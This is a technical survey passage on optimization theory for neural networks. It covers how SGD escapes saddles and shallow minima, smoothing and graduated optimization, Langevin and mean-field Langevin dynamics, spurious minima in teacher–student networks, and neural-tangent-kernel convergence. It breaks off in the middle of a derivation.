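In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018), Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues proved that plain SGD can leave saddles without added noise if the gradients of single examples have a mean squared component of at least γ along the direction of most negative curvature. In their experiments with neural networks, this component did not shrink as the networks grew wider or deeper. Their bound on the number of steps does not contain the dimension d, but in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues object that the bound grows as 1/γ⁴ and that γ generally scales as 1/d, which reintroduces a factor of d⁴. For SGD with added noise, they prove a bound of about 1/ε⁴ steps if each example's gradient changes smoothly, and d times as many if it does not.

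### A smooth function behind a rough one

Many shallow minima could come from sampling the data. The training loss f is an average over a finite sample, while F, the average over everything the data source could produce, may be much smoother. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, study this situation in general form. Their algorithm can evaluate only f, which may even have jumps, and f satisfies

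|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ ν

at every point. The values of F are bounded, its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and its Hessian changes by at most ρ. The goal is an approximate local minimum of F.

Because f and F differ by at most ν, a basin in f that F does not share is at most 2ν deep. If F never rises along some path out of a point x, then along that path f is at most F(x) + ν, which is at most f(x) + 2ν.

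The algorithm is random-direction search with a small random vector added to each step to escape saddles. It averages one-sided estimates over a batch of directions and uses a step size of 1/L. Since it descends on fₛ on average, the proof requires a radius s at which the approximate local minima of fₛ are also approximate local minima of F.

Two errors limit the choice of s. Smoothing changes the Hessian of F by at most ρ·s·√d, because a typical displacement has length s√d. The dents change the Hessian of the smoothed function by at most 2ν/s², which shrinks as s grows. Both have to stay below about √(ρε), the curvature that an approximate local minimum allows. The limit on the distortion of F gives s ≤ √(ε/(ρd)). With the largest such s, the limit on the effect of the dents becomes, up to a constant,

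ν ≤ ε^1.5/(√ρ·d)

At this radius, the gradient error is also at most about ε. The number of evaluations is polynomial in d, 1/ε, L, ρ and the range of F.

For a million parameters, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the radius is 0.0001 and the largest allowed ν is about 10⁻⁹, up to constants. A loss just above 1 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number is rounded in steps of about 10⁻⁷, so the dents allowed by the theorem are about a hundred times smaller than one rounding step.

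The factor 1/d appears because the curvature of F can vary. If F is quadratic, ρ is zero, so smoothing leaves its gradient unchanged at any radius and the calculation sets no limit on ν. This is why smoothing could remove a ripple of height 0.1 from the bowl x²/2. The theorem covers the worst F that its assumptions allow, so smoothing may remove much deeper dents from a particular loss.

### A matching lower bound

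Jin and colleagues also prove that, for small ε, no algorithm that evaluates f polynomially many times can tolerate a larger ν, except by logarithmic factors. In their proof, F is defined inside a ball as the bowl |x|² plus a term that depends on a random direction v, which the algorithm doesn't know. All of F's approximate local minima lie outside a thin band of points nearly perpendicular to v. Inside the band, the extra term is at most about 1/d when ρ and ε are 1, and f omits it, so evaluating f there returns only |x|².

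In high dimensions, nearly every point of the ball lies in the band. With a million parameters, the band extends 1.4% of the ball's radius to either side of its middle, yet a point chosen without knowledge of v falls outside it with probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Every evaluation in the band returns |x|², which does not depend on v, so later guesses are no better than the first. The gradient there does not depend on v either, so access to gradients would not help on this example.

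The lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can do better, applies only when ε is below about (M²ρ/d²)^(1/3), where M is the largest absolute value of F. With d = 10⁶ and M = ρ = 1, this limit is 10⁻⁴. At ε = 0.01 with the same d and ρ, the algorithm's guarantee still holds, but the lower bound applies only if M is about 1,000 or more.

With exponentially many evaluations, a search over a fine grid tolerates a ν of about ε^1.5, or 0.001 in the example, in any dimension. If ν is larger than that by a constant factor, no algorithm can reliably identify an approximate local minimum of F. Requiring polynomial time therefore reduces the tolerable ν by a factor of d.

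Jin and colleagues apply the theorem to a single artificial neuron that outputs the larger of w·x and 0. With Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, the training loss has sharp corners, but F is smooth away from w = 0 and has only one approximate local minimum in the region they consider. The guarantee requires about d⁴/ε³ examples for d parameters, which is 10¹¹ when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. They also find that an algorithm tolerates much larger errors if it can use a gradient close to that of F.

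### Langevin dynamics and shallow barriers

Random-direction search removes dents by averaging over them. Langevin dynamics climbs out of them, and Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound how long that takes. Their version uses mini-batch gradients and sets the strength of the added noise with an inverse temperature ξ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η·g(xₜ) + √(2η/ξ)·w

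Here g is the mini-batch gradient and w is a standard Gaussian vector. The added noise corresponds to ησ² = 2/ξ in the escape-time formula, so the time to leave a basin grows like exp(ξ·depth). A basin of depth 1/ξ slows the optimizer by a factor of only about e.

After a long enough run, the optimizer's positions follow a distribution proportional to exp(−ξf). Reaching this distribution can take exponentially long, because the optimizer has to visit all the deep basins in the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the *hitting time*, the number of steps before the optimizer first reaches a target set, such as the approximate local minima. The hitting time depends on the worst bottleneck. For every region outside the target, they divide the probability of a thin layer around its edge, per unit of thickness, by the probability of the region. The smallest of these ratios is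 the *restricted Cheeger constant* C. When C is below 1, the hitting time is at most a polynomial divided by C⁴.

Small dents change C by at most a constant factor. If f and F differ by at most 1/ξ, then ξf and ξF differ by at most 1, and C changes by a factor of at most e². The bound on the number of steps then grows by a factor of at most e⁸, or about 3,000, regardless of dimension. So if Langevin dynamics can find an approximate local minimum of F in polynomial time, it can also do so when run on f.

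The temperature cannot be arbitrarily high, because the optimizer also has to find the minima of F. With all smoothness constants equal to 1, the proof requires the inverse temperature ξ to be at least about 1/ε², or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. At that temperature, dents of depth 0.0001 are harmless, but escaping a basin of depth 0.01 takes time of order e¹⁰⁰.

These smoothness constants implicitly depend on d, because Zhang and colleagues sum the curvatures over all directions. Jin and colleagues convert the result to their own measure, which uses only the largest curvature. The guarantees then compare as follows for d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

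| Method | Tolerated ν | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics | ε²/d⁸ | 10⁻⁵² |
| Random-direction search on fₛ | ε^1.5/d | 10⁻⁹ |
| Grid search with exponentially many evaluations | ε^1.5 | 10⁻³ |

The first row shows what the proof guarantees, and Langevin dynamics may tolerate more. *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Du and Tong, 2019) gives a more direct proof, with tighter bounds on the time to reach points with a small gradient and the time to reach approximate local minima. Under suitable conditions, the first of these bounds does not depend on d.

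The guarantee does not apply to ordinary SGD. The proof needs a small step size η. As η shrinks, Langevin noise keeps its fixed temperature, but SGD's temperature, which is proportional to η/B, falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the noise is then too weak for SGD to escape local minima.

Their main application is learning a linear classifier from partly mislabelled data. They minimize its error rate directly by applying the value formula to a smoothed version of that rate. The method works in polynomial time for any constant probability of a wrong label below one half. An earlier method required that probability to be at most 1.8 in a million.

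These results do not cover networks with more parameters than training examples. Such a network can fit its training data far better than new data, so f is far below F where training ends, and ν is large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own analysis, and it also applies to the theorem of Jin and colleagues.

### Graduated optimization

A single smoothing radius has to be large enough to remove the dents and small enough to leave the minimum in place. *Graduated optimization* avoids this compromise by starting with a large radius and reducing it in stages, with each stage starting where the previous one ended. Blake and Zisserman set out the idea for computer vision in 1987. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) proves that it reaches a global minimum under two conditions. Its version of the method draws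 displacements uniformly from a ball of radius s and halves s at every stage.

- *Centering*: the minimum of the function smoothed with radius s/2 lies within s/2 of the minimum of fₛ.
- *Local strong convexity*: within 3s of its minimum, fₛ curves upward in every direction with a strength of at least some fixed k.

Both conditions must hold at every radius. At the end of a stage, the optimizer is within s/4 of the minimum of fₛ. The next minimum is at most s/2 from that one, so the optimizer starts the next stage within 3s/4 of it. This distance is 1.5 times the new radius, s/2, and well inside the region where the new function is strongly convex. Each halving of s quadruples the bound on the number of steps in a stage, so the last stage takes most of the steps, and the total grows like 1/(k²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. With only loss values and no gradients, the total grows like d²/(k²ε⁴).

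Centering rules out functions on which the smoothed minimum leads to the wrong basin. One example is the bowl x²/2 with a well of depth 10 and width 0.1 at x = 3. With Gaussian smoothing and s reduced from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the lowest point of fₛ is near 0 for the first three radii. At 0.125 the well is deep enough again for the lowest point to be near 3. The minimum has moved by almost 3, but centering allows a move of at most 0.125. The optimizer stays near 0 and never reaches the well. Reducing s more slowly does not help, because fₛ keeps a local minimum near 0.

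Local strong convexity is a stronger condition than graduated optimization needs. The ripple on a bowl does not satisfy it, because at s = 0.05 the smoothed function still curves downward 0.15 from its minimum. Graduated optimization nevertheless reaches a global minimum on this example.

Hazan and colleagues also tried the method on a small two-layer network with 30 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They ran SGD for 50,000 steps, until progress had slowed, and then continued with a fixed smoothing radius of 1, 3, 5 or 7. Larger radii led to faster progress but higher final errors. Starting with a radius of 7 and reducing it in stages gave a much better solution than SGD. The network has about 3,300 weights, so a radius of 7 changes each weight by only about 0.12. Plots of the loss near the point where SGD slowed showed that it was still moving slowly downhill along a narrow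 valley, so the test is better evidence that smoothing speeds progress along valleys than that it helps escape basins.

### Does SGD do this by itself?

Sato and Iiduka argue that ordinary training is already graduated optimization. Since SGD's smoothing radius is proportional to η/√B, it shrinks whenever the step size η falls or the batch size B grows. In their view, this helps explain why a decreasing step size works better than a fixed one. If the noise has heavy tails with index α, the radius is proportional to η/B^((α − 1)/α). With α = 1.5, a batch eight times as large halves the radius, whereas with finite-variance noise it divides the radius by 2.8.

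They also weaken the conditions of Hazan and colleagues by replacing strong convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and a requirement that the loss grow at least quadratically with distance from a single minimum. In their example, x²/2 + ζ·sin²(x), the original conditions hold only for ζ below 0.5, where the function is convex. The weaker conditions hold for ζ up to about 6.37, including values above about 2.30, where the function has spurious minima.

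This gain nearly disappears in high dimensions. The conditions must hold within three typical displacement lengths of the minimum, a distance of 3s√d. With 100 parameters and s = 0.075, this distance already reaches the nearest spurious minimum, which forms about 2.25 from the origin, although smoothing has removed only 1% of the ripple. The limit on ζ falls to about 2.33, so the conditions exclude almost every function in this family that has spurious minima.

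Sato and Iiduka state that, under the weaker conditions, SGD with decreasing noise gets within ε of the global minimum in a number of steps of order 1/ε². For noise with finite variance, their proof does not establish this. Let r be their bound on the typical length of the noise in one step. Every stage has to bring the smoothed loss within μ₂r²/2 of its minimum, where μ₂ is the quadratic growth constant. Their bound on the error that remains however long the stage lasts is

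2L(1 + 4L²)·r²/(μ₁μ₂(2 − ηL))

where μ₁ is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant. Neither μ₁ nor μ₂ can exceed L, so the remaining error bound is more than 4Lr², while the stage needs it to be below Lr²/2. The formula for the length of a stage then gives a negative number of steps.

The difficulty is the same scatter that spoiled SGD's result on the ripple. Hazan and colleagues avoid it because their smoothing radius is separate from the step size, so they can shrink the steps within a stage while keeping the radius fixed. In SGD, the step size also determines the smoothing radius. Reducing the step size in stages may still help for the reason Sato and Iiduka give, but their theorem is not evidence that it does.

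## What has been proved for two-layer networks

The guarantees for general functions assume properties of the loss that nobody has verified for a real network. Some two-layer networks are simple enough that the loss has an exact formula, so theorists can check whether spurious minima exist and whether noisy gradient descent escapes them. Most of this work uses a *teacher–student* setup, in which a fixed teacher network labels random inputs and a student network learns to reproduce the labels. The inputs are Gaussian and unlimited in number, so f is the average loss over all possible inputs, and any basin in f comes from the network rather than from a finite sample.

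### Where spurious minima exist

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied student networks that sum the outputs of N ReLU neurons, each computing max(0, w·x). The teacher network has the same form, with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. For every N from 6 to 20, the loss has spurious local minima.

Safran and Shamir's proof starts by running noiseless gradient descent on a computer to a point where the gradient is almost zero, the loss is clearly above zero, and the loss curves upward in every direction. Using arithmetic with guaranteed precision, they then bounded how fast the curvature could change nearby. These bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at its center, so a local minimum lies inside the sphere. In the example with six neurons, five student neurons each match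 one teacher neuron and also lean towards the sixth, while the last student neuron points away from the sixth.

Noiseless descent often ends in these minima. The table gives the share of 1,000 random starts that ended in one, for students with as many neurons as the teacher and for students with one or two more.

| Teacher neurons | Same number in the student | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
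| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

These spurious minima are not very bad. With 20 neurons, their average loss was 0.033, while a student that always output the teacher's mean output would have a loss of about 3.4. The students at these minima therefore explain about 99% of the variance in the labels.

The experiments used no noise, and the proof gives no barrier heights, so the escape-time formulas cannot predict how long SGD would stay in these basins. The table does show another remedy, since adding two neurons removed the problem in every network that Safran and Shamir tried, with up to 20 neurons. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this pattern for several families of symmetric spurious minima. Adding two neurons eliminates all of them and creates no new ones,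 and for one family a single added neuron is enough.

Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima with fewer than six neurons. For two neurons, Li, Wu and colleagues (*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, 2026) proved that there are none, as long as the teacher's weight vectors are at most 90° apart and neither student neuron has zero weights. They showed that every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, and that noiseless gradient descent with very small steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

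From a small random start, both student neurons first turn towards the line halfway between the two teacher neurons and grow until they nearly coincide. This brings the student close to a saddle point, where it stays until the small initial difference between the neurons has grown enough to separate them. For a fixed starting scale, the predicted waiting time includes a term of ½·ln d, where d is the input dimension, so raising d from 100 to 10,000 adds about 2.3 units of time, or 230 steps at a step size of 0.01. Noise might shorten this wait, but the theorem proves that it isn't necessary.

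### A convolutional network with one trap

The clearest proof that noise overcomes a spurious minimum in a neural network is in *Towards Understanding the Importance of Noise in Training Neural Networks* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The network divides its input into k patches of p numbers each. It takes the dot product of each patch with the same *filter*, a vector w of p weights with norm 1, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The output is the sum of the k results, weighted by a vector a. The teacher has the same form, with filter w* and output weights a*.

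The loss depends on the filter only through the angle φ between w and w*:

f = (1/4π)·[(π − 1)(|a|² + |a*|²) − 2(g(φ) − 1)·⟨a, a*⟩ + (Σa − Σa*)²]

Here Σa is the sum of the output weights, and g(φ) = (π − φ)·cos φ + sin φ, which falls from π at 0° to 1 at 90° and 0 at 180°.

The trap is easiest to see when the teacher's output weights sum to zero. If φ is below 90°, g is above 1, and descent moves a towards a positive multiple of a*. Once ⟨a, a*⟩ is positive, the filter rotates towards w* as well. If φ is above 90°, the output weights instead move towards a negative multiple of a*, which rotates the filter further away until it points exactly opposite to w* and a = −a*/(π − 1). The loss there is about 0.133·|a*|², compared with 0.170·|a*|² for a student that outputs nothing, so this solution is far worse than those of Safran and Shamir.

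The formula also gives the depth of the basin. To leave the basin, the filter has to pass through φ = 90°, where g is 1 and the loss is at least 0.170·|a*|². The depth is therefore about 0.037·|a*|², which is 22% of the loss of a student that always outputs zero.

When Σa* is large, the trap disappears. The last term of the loss forces Σa to match Σa*, which keeps ⟨a, a*⟩ positive even when the filter points in the wrong direction. With 25 patches, this happens once the ratio (Σa*)²/|a*|² exceeds about 8.6. Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit this threshold. At a ratio of 4, gradient descent without noise failed in 27% of 1,000 runs from random starts. It failed in half the runs at a ratio of 0 and in none at a ratio of 9. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier proof by Du, Lee, Tian and others that the probability of getting stuck lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

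### How the noise removes the trap

Zhou and colleagues perturb the weights by drawing the displacements of w and a uniformly from balls of radius R and R′, respectively, and rescale the filter to length 1 after every step. The theorem covers two phases, the first with a large R and the second with a small one.

Smoothing enters the proof in a lemma about the large radius. The gradient for the output weights contains the filter only through g(φ), so displacing the filter replaces g(φ) with its average over the displaced angles. If R is much larger than 1, the filter's length, the displaced filter points in an almost uniformly random direction. In high dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to w*, where g is close to 1. Writing φ = 90° − t, with t in radians, gives

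g = t·sin t + cos t + (π/2)·sin t ≈ 1 + t²/2 + (π/2)·t

The last term averages to zero over random directions, and t² averages about 1/p, so g averages about 1 + 1/(2p). This average is slightly above 1 whatever the filter's actual angle, which breaks the loop that creates the trap. The output weights now always move towards a positive multiple of a*, and the filter then rotates towards w*.

The displacement must be large because the original filter still biases the average. If w points directly away from w*, this bias lowers the average of g by about π/(2R), so R must exceed roughly πp, or about 19 for a filter with 6 weights. The theorem uses a larger radius, proportional to k·p². Smoothing on this scale averages over nearly all possible filters and leaves only a weak signal.

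The first phase therefore cannot find an accurate solution. It ends with the filter within 75° of w* and with ⟨a, a*⟩ positive. In the second phase, R falls below 1, the average of g rises towards π, and the weights converge to within any chosen distance of the teacher's. A smaller distance requires a smaller R.

The number of steps grows polynomially with k, p and the accuracy. In the first phase it is about k⁴p⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 10¹⁴ for k = 100 patches and p = 6 filter weights. In the experiments, 8,000 steps were enough for all 1,000 runs in each of the 36 settings to reach the global optimum. The runs started with R = 36 and R′ = 1, and both were multiplied by 0.4 after every 400 steps.

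The theorem allows any starting direction for the filter, which Zhou and colleagues call arbitrary initialization, but the output weights must start in a ball of radius |Σa*|/√k around zero. When Σa* = 0, the hardest case, this ball is a single point, and the spurious optimum lies outside it. The experiments go further than the theorem here, because the runs started at the spurious optimum.

Injected noise is provably sufficient to avoid the trap in this network, but it isn't necessary. A random start gets stuck with probability at most 3/4, so the chance that 16 independent noiseless runs all fail is at most about 1%. An extra filter is not a reliable substitute for noise, since Zhou and colleagues still found spurious optima that trapped noiseless descent when the student had two filters and the teacher had one.

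The proof also gives little insight into ordinary SGD. Its extension to mini-batches requires batches large enough that the sampled gradient is nearly exact, so it shows only that the result still holds with slight sampling noise. In the experiments, SGD with a batch size of 4 also left the spurious optimum in every run. However, Zhou and colleagues could not analyze this noise because it depends on the current weights in a complicated way. The experiments also do not show whether SGD smoothed the basin away or climbed out of it.

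Zhou and colleagues compare their result with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, who assume one-point convexity without proving that any particular network has it. In this network, the unsmoothed loss lacks one-point convexity even close to the global optimum. The proof relies on a weaker property, which concerns one group of weights at a time, holds only in certain regions and allows a constant error:

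⟨−∇, x* − x⟩ ≥ c·|x − x*|² − γ

Here x is either the filter or the output weights, x* is the teacher's value for that group, and ∇ is the average gradient at the displaced points. Because of the error γ, the inequality guarantees progress only until x is within about √(γ/c) of x*, so the noise has to shrink for x to get closer.

### Learning one hidden direction

Smoothing can also help where there is no basin to escape. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, study a *single-index model*, in which the label depends on the input x only through its component along one hidden direction w*:

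y = h(w*·x) + random error

The function h is known, and the student is a single neuron with the same h and a weight vector w of length 1. Training is online, with one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of samples.

The difficulty depends on the *information exponent* j of h. This is the degree of the first nonconstant term when h is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. ReLU has j = 1, x² has j = 2 and x³ − 3x has j = 3. When the overlap α = w·w* between the student and the hidden direction is small, the loss is approximately a constant minus a multiple of α^j.

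A random start in d dimensions has an overlap α of about 1/√d with w*. With d = 10,000 and j = 4, α is about 0.01, and the slope of the loss in the direction of w* is of order α³ = 10⁻⁶. In plain SGD, the gradient from one example has a length of about √d = 100, nearly all of it random, so the noise is roughly 10⁸ times larger than the signal.

This obstacle is a flat region rather than a basin. For j = 4, the loss slopes downward from α = 0 in both directions, so there is no barrier to cross. It is a degenerate saddle, because the second derivative along w* vanishes at α = 0. Plain SGD escapes it with enough samples.

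How many samples it needs follows from a short calculation. With the best step size, the overlap grows per step by about the squared signal divided by the squared length of the noisy gradient, all divided by α. For plain SGD this gives

growth of α per step ≈ α^(2j − 3)/d

When j is at least 3, growing from 1/√d to a constant then takes about d·(√d)^(2j − 4) = d^(j − 1) steps. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath had already proved this rate and shown that a class of online SGD methods cannot improve on it.

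Damian and colleagues replace the loss of each example by its average over displaced weight vectors. They add R·z to w, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w, and rescale the result to length 1. For j = 4, the average of the fourth power of the displaced overlap is proportional to

α⁴ + 6α²R²/d + a constant

because z·w* has a typical size of 1/√d and its odd powers average to zero. The middle term gives the smoothed loss ordinary downward curvature at α = 0, so the saddle is no longer degenerate. Rescaling also shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. With R = d^(1/4), the largest radius that the theorem allows, the number of samples falls to about d^(j/2).

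| | Plain SGD | SGD on the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed, for j ≥ 3 | d^(j − 1) | d^(j/2) |
| With d = 10,000 and j = 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Once w is close to w*, the algorithm switches off the smoothing and needs about d/ε more samples to bring the loss within ε of its lowest value. For ε = 0.01, this adds only 10⁶ samples in the example. The theorem also requires the starting overlap to have the right sign and a size of at least about 1/√d. In experiments with j = 3, 4 and 5 and d from 256 to 8,192, the number of samples grew approximately as d^(j/2).

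The radius is again large. In the example R is 10, so the displacement is ten times as long as w. The algorithm also uses the exact average over displacements, which reduces the squared length of the gradient noise to at most about d/R^(2j). Weight perturbation with one random displacement per step would leave about d/R². The benefit comes from averaging, and extra randomness in the steps would reduce it.

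Smoothing is therefore enough to reduce the number of samples from d^(j − 1) to d^(j/2), but it is not the only way. Damian and colleagues also prove a lower bound for algorithms that learn only from correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs, a class that includes gradient descent on this loss. Under a standard heuristic, the bound implies that such algorithms need about d^(j/2) samples unless they make exponentially many queries. An algorithm by Chen and Meka that lies outside this class learns polynomial functions h from only about d samples. For j = 1 or 2, plain SGD also needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, so smoothing offers no improvement.

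Damian and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that ordinary mini-batch SGD with a well-chosen step size and batch size also achieves d^(j/2), because its accumulated scatter smooths the loss. Their theorem is good evidence that smoothing helps, but not that SGD's own noise provides the smoothing.

When the set of examples is fixed, the same flat region can contain real basins. Earlier work suggests that this happens in tensor PCA, a closely related problem of recovering a direction from noisy data, where the loss appears to have exponentially many local minima near zero overlap when data are scarce. The population signal is so weak there that sampling errors dominate the shape of the loss. Smoothing also reduces the data needed for tensor PCA. This has been proved for third-order tensors, and heuristic arguments support it for higher orders.

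### Very wide networks with added noise

Another group of theorems covers networks so wide that the parameters of any one neuron hardly matter. Such a network averages the outputs of N neurons, each with its own parameters θ. In the limit of large N, the distribution q of θ over the neurons fully describes the network, and the network's output is the average neuron output under q.

The training problem is convex as a function of q. If we build a network from half the neurons of network A and half the neurons of network B, its output is the average of their outputs. For a convex loss such as squared error, its loss is therefore at most the average of theirs. Gradient descent instead changes q by shifting every neuron a little, and the loss can still have spurious minima as a function of the neurons' positions.

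*Mean-field Langevin dynamics* adds Gaussian noise to every neuron at each step:

θ ← θ − η·∇V(θ) + √(2ητ)·u

Here V(θ) is the rate at which the loss changes as a little more of the network's weight goes to neurons with parameters θ, u is a standard Gaussian vector, and τ is the temperature. In the limit of many neurons and small steps, this is descent on

F(q) + τ·E[log q(θ)]

where F is the loss, including a penalty on large parameters. The second term is the negative of the entropy of q, so it penalizes distributions that concentrate on a few values of θ. The combined objective has a single minimum, at which q is proportional to exp(−V/τ).

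Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently proved that the dynamics converge to this minimum exponentially fast. The excess of the objective over its lowest value after time t is at most

exp(−2τρt) × the excess at the start

The *log-Sobolev constant* ρ measures how quickly the position of a single particle in the landscape V stops depending on where it started. Nitanda and colleagues also cover finite step sizes.

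This result differs from the escape-time theory for a fixed network. Written with the ordinary gradient of the loss, the update is Langevin dynamics at temperature τ/N. If the basin's depth stayed fixed as N grew, the formula exp(depth/temperature) would give escape times that grow exponentially with N, but the convergence rate of the mean-field dynamics does not depend on N. Each neuron contributes only 1/N of the output, so it can cross a barrier on its own while raising the loss by only about 1/N of its value, and the neurons never have to cross together.

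The price is the dependence on τ. Suppose that the part of V that comes from the data always lies between −b and b, and that the penalty is c·|θ|². The penalty alone gives ρ = 2c/τ, and a standard lemma shows that the bounded part lowers this by a factor of at most exp(2b/τ). The guaranteed rate 2τρ is then

4c·exp(−2b/τ)

With b = 1, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.05 slows the guaranteed convergence by a factor of e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. As with escape from a basin, the rate depends exponentially on depth divided by temperature, but here the depth is that of a single neuron's landscape. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) proves a faster rate near the optimum, but at low temperature the gain is typically a factor of about 1/τ, far too small to offset the exponential slowdown.

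A high temperature, however, changes the solution. Where the data do not affect the parameters, each parameter has a Gaussian distribution with variance τ/(2c). In an illustration by Nitanda and colleagues, τ and c are both 0.01, which gives a variance of 0.5. Reaching the minimum of F itself requires τ to fall toward zero, and Chizat proves convergence when τ falls as A/ln t for a large enough constant A. Halving τ on this schedule means squaring the elapsed time, so if τ reaches a given level after a million units of time, it takes a trillion to reach half that level.

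*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022) proves that a network with finitely many neurons stays close to the infinitely wide one however long training runs. According to *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025), the error after long training is of order 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier result with the same rate at every time during training. The constant multiplying 1/N depends on the problem, so these results do not determine how wide a given network must be.

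Adding noise of fixed strength is enough for two-layer networks to converge to the regularized optimum, but nobody has shown that noise is necessary. Nitanda and colleagues cite several proofs that noiseless descent reaches a global optimum in the infinite-width limit under suitable conditions. With noise, a convergence rate can be proved under weaker conditions. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the noiseless proofs often rely on infinite training time. Li and colleagues add that earlier analyses of teacher networks with several neurons need exponentially wide student networks if they rely on mean-field convergence.

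The theorems also do not cover the networks in which Safran and Shamir found spurious minima. Those networks use ReLU, which is neither smooth nor bounded, and Nitanda and colleagues verify their assumptions for neurons with smooth, bounded outputs. The theorems assume Langevin noise, so they do not cover SGD's sampling noise either. Tsipory and colleagues avoid both the infinite-width limit and the log-Sobolev constant, and also treat networks with more than one hidden layer.

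## What has been proved for deep networks

Theorems about training deep networks mostly concern networks so wide that gradient descent fits the training data without noise. Tsipory and colleagues add noise in that setting, but not to escape from basins. Their proof builds on the proof for the noiseless case, which depends on a matrix called the neural tangent kernel.

### Why very wide networks converge without noise

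Let hᵢ(x) be the network's output on training example i when its weights are x, and let rᵢ be the error, the output minus the label. With squared error the loss is

f(x) = (1/2n)·(r₁² + … + rₙ²)

The *neural tangent kernel* K is an n-by-n matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the inner product of ∇hᵢ and ∇hⱼ. It measures how much a step that corrects the output on example j also changes the output on example i. Under noiseless descent with very small steps, the errors change at the rate −Kr/n, so the loss changes at the rate −rᵀKr/n². If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then rᵀKr is at least λ|r|² = 2nλf, and

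df/dt ≤ −(2λ/n)·f

The loss therefore falls exponentially to zero as long as λ stays above some fixed positive value. Spurious minima can lie only where K is singular, because wherever λ is positive, the n gradients ∇hᵢ are linearly independent. Since ∇f is the sum of these gradients weighted by rᵢ/n, it can then be zero only if every error is zero.

At a random start, λ grows in proportion to the width N, the number of neurons per layer. The hard part is showing that λ stays large while the weights move. Du, Zhai and colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks, when no two inputs are parallel, in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018). If the network is wide enough, every neuron's weights stay close to their starting values for the whole run, so K hardly changes. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends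 the result to deep networks. The width its proof requires grows exponentially with depth for ordinary networks, but only polynomially for residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers.

Later proofs need less width. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) require the number of parameters to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that slower growth is not enough.

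Noise is therefore unnecessary in this regime, and sampling noise makes the proofs harder. Tsipory and colleagues compare the widths that different theorems require for n training examples. For deep networks trained without noise, a theorem by Nguyen and Mondelli requires one layer with about n² neurons. For SGD, a theorem by Zou and Gu requires a width of about n¹⁷, and one by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song requires about n²⁴. With 1,000 examples, n¹⁷ is 10⁵¹ neurons. In both SGD proofs, the noise is an error to control.

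A limitation of this approach is that a network whose weights barely move behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this *lazy training*, and practical networks do not seem to work this way.

### Langevin dynamics on a deep network

Tsipory and colleagues keep the kernel but let the weights move. Their network has a fixed number of hidden layers, each N neurons wide, and a single output. The activation function must be smooth, and bounded in the last hidden layer, so tanh qualifies but ReLU does not. The labels can be any bounded numbers. The inputs must all have the same length and be distinct enough from one another, which random inputs usually are.

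Training follows regularized Langevin dynamics, the limit for very small steps of

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η·(∇f(xₜ) + Λxₜ/ξ) + √(2η/ξ)·u

Here ξ is the inverse temperature, u is a standard Gaussian vector, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' inverse initial variances. The term Λxₜ/ξ pulls the weights towards zero and exactly balances the noise. Without data, each weight would wander far from its starting value, but the joint distribution of the weights would stay the same as at initialization. With data, the long-run distribution is the initial one multiplied by exp(−ξf) and normalized.

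The central step is a *change-of-measure inequality*, which limits how likely something can become during training if it was very unlikely at the start. It comes from a form of the second law of thermodynamics: the difference between the current distribution of the weights and the long-run one, measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence, never grows. Since the long-run distribution differs from the initial one only by the factor exp(−ξf), the weights can never become very untypical of a random start. For any event B and any α > 1,

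Pₜ(B) ≤ (E₀[exp(2(α − 1)ξf)])^(1/(2α)) · P₀(B)^((α − 1)/α)

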